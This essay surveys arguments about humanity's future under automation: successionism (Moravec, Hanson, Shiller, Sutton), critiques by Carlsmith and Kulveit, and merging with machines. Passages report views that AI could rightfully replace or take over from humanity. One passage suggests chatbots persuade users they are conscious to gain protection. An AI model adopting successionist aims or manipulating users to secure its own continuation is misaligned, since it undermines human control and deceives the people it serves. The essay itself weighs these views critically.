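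In 1930, John Maynard Keynes wrote that the behaviour of the idle rich was a depressing sign of how others would use their leisure. More encouragingly, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that winning a large lottery prize made Swedes more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. But most winners keep working, so the study is better evidence of the benefits of money than of the effects of idleness.

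Children may be the most encouraging example of people being valued without being economically useful. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how American children stopped contributing to family income between about 1870 and 1930, while adults came to treat them as more precious. But their parents loved them and had the power to protect them, and people in a fully automated world couldn't count on their machines for love or protection. Most children also expect to take charge of their own lives eventually, which makes their dependence easier to accept.

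### Arguments for machine successors

People often want something they value to continue after they die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that many activities, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to us if we knew humanity would soon end. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher suggests that machines with partly human qualities could supply the future Scheffler thinks we need. Successionism is the stronger view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of life.

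Hans Moravec argues in *Mind Children* that much of what makes us human comes from culture, and that machines will inherit that culture and develop it further than we can. He concludes that the machines will be our children, and that we can let them take over, just as ageing parents hand over to their children. The comparison leaves out our human children, who would also expect to inherit.

Hanson makes a more biological argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines genes as whatever codes for the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. He argues that people are now giving AI cultural traits such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which it will pass on when it builds more AI. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them for being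 strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) accuses Hanson of a basic confusion. His definition does hide an important difference between passing on ideas and having children. A childless teacher may pass her ideas on to thousands of pupils, but she has no descendants in the ordinary sense. A parent's instinct to protect a baby doesn't extend to everyone who has read the same books. What natural selection favours is also a poor guide to what people should want.

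Hanson's other argument, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, doesn't depend on calling AIs descendants. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, someone with 50 years left to live would see 2,500 years' worth of change. Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours even if they are human, so fear of AI with different values is mostly fear of the future.

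Critics reply that human descendants would differ from us less than machines might. One argues, in an exchange at Overcoming Bias, that our biological descendants can only invent cultures that a human mind can hold, while digital minds could vary far more widely. A reader of *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* adds that human generations have seldom had both the power and the desire to exterminate their elders. Hanson's premises therefore support the claim that values will change, but not the claim that all changes are equally dangerous.

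*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that people should choose to be replaced. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every morally important feature of human ones, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out vices such as cruelty. He also holds that we ought to make future lives much better whenever the sacrifice for us would be fairly small, even if our choice changes who will exist. He concludes that, since land, energy and materials are limited, we should let humanity die out to make room for artificial lives once they are much better than human ones and use resources more efficiently.

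Shiller defends the principle by comparing it with a more familiar duty not to ruin the future for our own benefit. Climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in a hotter world in 2200 might never have been born under a better policy. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't say that the worse policy had made them worse off, yet most of us think that policy would be wrong. Shiller infers that the duty concerns how well future beings live, whoever they are. If so, it is hard to explain why we should avoid making the future worse but needn't make it better.

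He proposes letting each generation be smaller than the last, without killing anyone or banning people from having children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8 billion to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He expects artificial companions to keep the last people from being lonely.

He also answers several objections. If a good life needs some struggle, he argues, engineers could give artificial minds the right amount of it. Medicine might improve human lives too, but human bodies would still be hard to repair and expensive to feed. If humanity adds to the world's diversity, a few small communities would be enough to preserve that diversity. These replies are consistent with his premises, and he acknowledges that sceptics may see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of those premises.

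Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, thinks some form of succession is inevitable. In an interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he argues that nobody can decide on humanity's behalf how to run the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concludes that the future belongs to AI or to people enhanced by it.

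Sutton's premises are less certain than he suggests. More intelligent parties don't always end up in control, and countries have sometimes held back a technology without needing a world government. For example, scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. But cloning people would bring far less money and military power than advanced AI, so this example is only modestly encouraging.

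Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be bad, but Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome it. He regards the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He adds that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is poor. Patel replied that people would worry about handing power to future humans if they expected those humans to be Nazis, so kinship alone is not enough. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Even if he is right, people could avoid enslaving AI systems without giving them the whole world.

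### What people could lose by being replaced

Replacement would be a disaster if the machines had no experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to his idea of a rich economy with nobody conscious in it and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Shiller assumes that people can create conscious machines but says he can't properly defend that assumption in his paper. He calls it very reasonable to think we might never know whether we had succeeded.

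Doubt about whether machines would be conscious doesn't by itself defeat Shiller's argument. Suppose an artificial life would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the machine were conscious, and nothing otherwise. Even with a 20% chance of consciousness, it would be worth twice as much as a human life on average. But human extinction would be very hard to reverse, and people would lose little by waiting to learn more. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a delay of a thousand years uses up one-millionth of that time. On Shiller's premises, people therefore have a reason to study consciousness for centuries before deciding.

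The interests of people now alive are another reason to object, at least to successions that might happen without a deliberate choice. Hanson admits that a peaceful retirement for "older minds" is far from certain if cultures change very fast. In a discussion at Econlib (2016), he denied being indifferent to human extinction in a world of emulated minds (software copies of human brains). If an event reduced the total value of the future universe from 5.0 to 4.9, he said, the harm could still be huge. He also mocked the idea that only creatures made from the usual atoms could matter. But someone can accept that software minds would matter and still think people are entitled to go on living and having children.

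Machines might give up very little by respecting that entitlement. Shiller's argument depends on people and machines competing for Earth's resources, but almost all of the Sun's energy misses Earth. A machine civilisation that used this energy could leave the whole planet to people with little loss. The competition would be more serious while machines were still confined to Earth.

Many people also value humanity itself, not just the amount of happiness in the world. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for a happier boy, even if the exchange harmed nobody. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to human beings in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. Shiller warns that such attachments also produce bias towards people's own race or sex. The comparison with racial or sexual bias is a good argument against torturing a conscious machine because it isn't human, but a weaker one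 against wanting human life to continue, because a mother can love her own son best without harming the neighbours' children.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's charge of prejudice seriously. He accepts that fear of strangers has often led to cruelty, but points out that some strangers are dangerous. Hanson expects AI to have fairly human values because it will have to fit into human jobs, and expects laws to restrain it. Carlsmith doubts that training for a job would produce human values, and thinks laws might fail to protect people once AIs had most of the power. One reader defends Hanson by observing that clever people have never united against everyone else. AIs might also have too little in common to unite, which would make a joint attack harder.

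Carlsmith then asks what follows if Hanson is right that values will drift. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, and he would be glad that later generations had abandoned his view. But Hanson says reason isn't the main cause of such changes, so our descendants' values might horrify us even after we fully understood them. That seems to be a reason to steer the future more.

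Steering has dangers too. In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith compares someone who wants to rearrange the whole universe to suit her values with the standard example of a dangerous AI, one that turns everything into paperclips. Their goals differ, but either might push everyone else aside. He would rather rely on the norms that let people with different values live together. Under these norms, you can't replace your neighbour's hobby in his own garden with something you think is better, but he can't torture anyone there. The norms would forbid an AI to kill people and use their atoms, even to build happier beings. They would also forbid brainwashing, and Carlsmith thinks current training treats AIs in ways that would be unacceptable if they were people.

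The norms favour sharing the future, with neither side replacing or owning the other. But people respect one another's gardens partly because police and courts protect them, and an AI that could ignore both would respect the boundary only if it chose to. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it would. He compares careless trust in AI to the case of Timothy Treadwell, an activist who was gentle towards wild grizzly bears but was eaten by one.

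*Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, Jan Kulveit, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionism attracts people because it relieves an uncomfortable conflict. Many people who build AI want to think of themselves as good, but know the arguments that it could be disastrous. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and people like to be on the winning side. Believing that machines are our worthy heirs lets them see a frightening project as heroic. Kulveit adds that AI personas might spread the belief themselves, since chatbots that persuade users that they are conscious can win attention and protection.

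One reader objected that this kind of explanation could discredit almost any belief. People may fear AI, for instance, because they enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict or solve anything, and because almost no philosophers endorse the versions he discusses. But Shiller is a philosopher, and he published a careful version in an academic journal. If people have a suspicious motive for accepting an argument, that is a reason to check it closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

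Kulveit also objects that successionists often defend the modest claim that some future handover might be good, then act as if the most likely handovers would be good. Shiller's argument covers only machines that people carefully design to be happy and kind, so it doesn't support handing over to whichever systems win a commercial or military race. Kulveit also thinks people could become much wiser, both individually and together, and should do so before making a decision that binds everyone after them. He adds that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so a handover soon would probably require force or deception. A successionist who shares Sutton's view that change should be voluntary would have to wait until people changed their minds.

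### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, which might let them avoid both idleness and replacement. Musk helped found Neuralink in 2016 partly so that people could keep up with AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) places Kurzweil's vision, like Moravec's, in a tradition that hopes to free the mind from an imperfect body.

The technology is still far from merging people with AI. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and lets people control a computer by thought, which is a great help to those who can't move their hands. About a dozen people had received it by September 2025. But a faster connection might do little for a healthy person's thinking. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimated that people take in about a billion bits of information a second through their senses, but think and act at only about 10 bits a second. If they are right, the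 brain would be the slowest part of any merged mind.

Suppose a woman does 99.9% of her thinking on chips and has to decide whether to sell the family farm. She may still have a human role despite her small biological share, just as a rider chooses the road while the horse supplies most of the strength. A better test than the size of that share is whether her decision would change if she cared more about the farm. But the chips might also influence what she cares about by affecting which memories come to mind. Switching them off for a week might not help her check, because with a thousandth of her usual capacity she might no longer understand the question.

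Defenders of merging with AI could reply that the machine part would be the person herself. An adult's mind has little in common with the mind she had at three, but nobody thinks the child has lost control to a stranger. This reply is convincing if the machine part grows out of the person's own memories and choices, but much less so if one company supplies the same part to millions of customers and can change it with an update.

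Sutton describes a related danger for AIs that absorb knowledge from copies of themselves. He told Patel that the new material could contain hidden goals and "could take over you". A person who merged with AI would run the same risk, and would also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Second Sight, for example, made electronic implants that gave some blind people limited vision. It stopped supporting the implants in about 2020, after more than 350 people around the world had received one.

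Danaher considers a "Cyborg Utopia", in which people merge with machines, and rejects it. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he thinks merging would make people too dependent on technology and keep them working, when he hoped automation would end work. People who merged to stay useful would have to upgrade themselves whenever their competitors did.

Competition would also give employers a financial reason to drop the biological part. Suppose a merged worker produces $100,000 of value a year, of which her brain contributes 1%, and her food and housing cost $15,000. An employer who used the machine part alone would lose $1,000 of output and save $15,000. Something similar has already happened in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which players could consult a computer, and for some years the best teams of people and computers beat computers playing alone. Chess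 programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

A person who had merged with an AI could still keep her biological brain because she valued it, as people now keep gardens that cost more than the vegetables are worth. She would need income that didn't depend on her work, such as from shares or a public dividend, and laws that protected it. If she had to live on what her merged mind earned, she would face pressure to replace more and more of the biological part.
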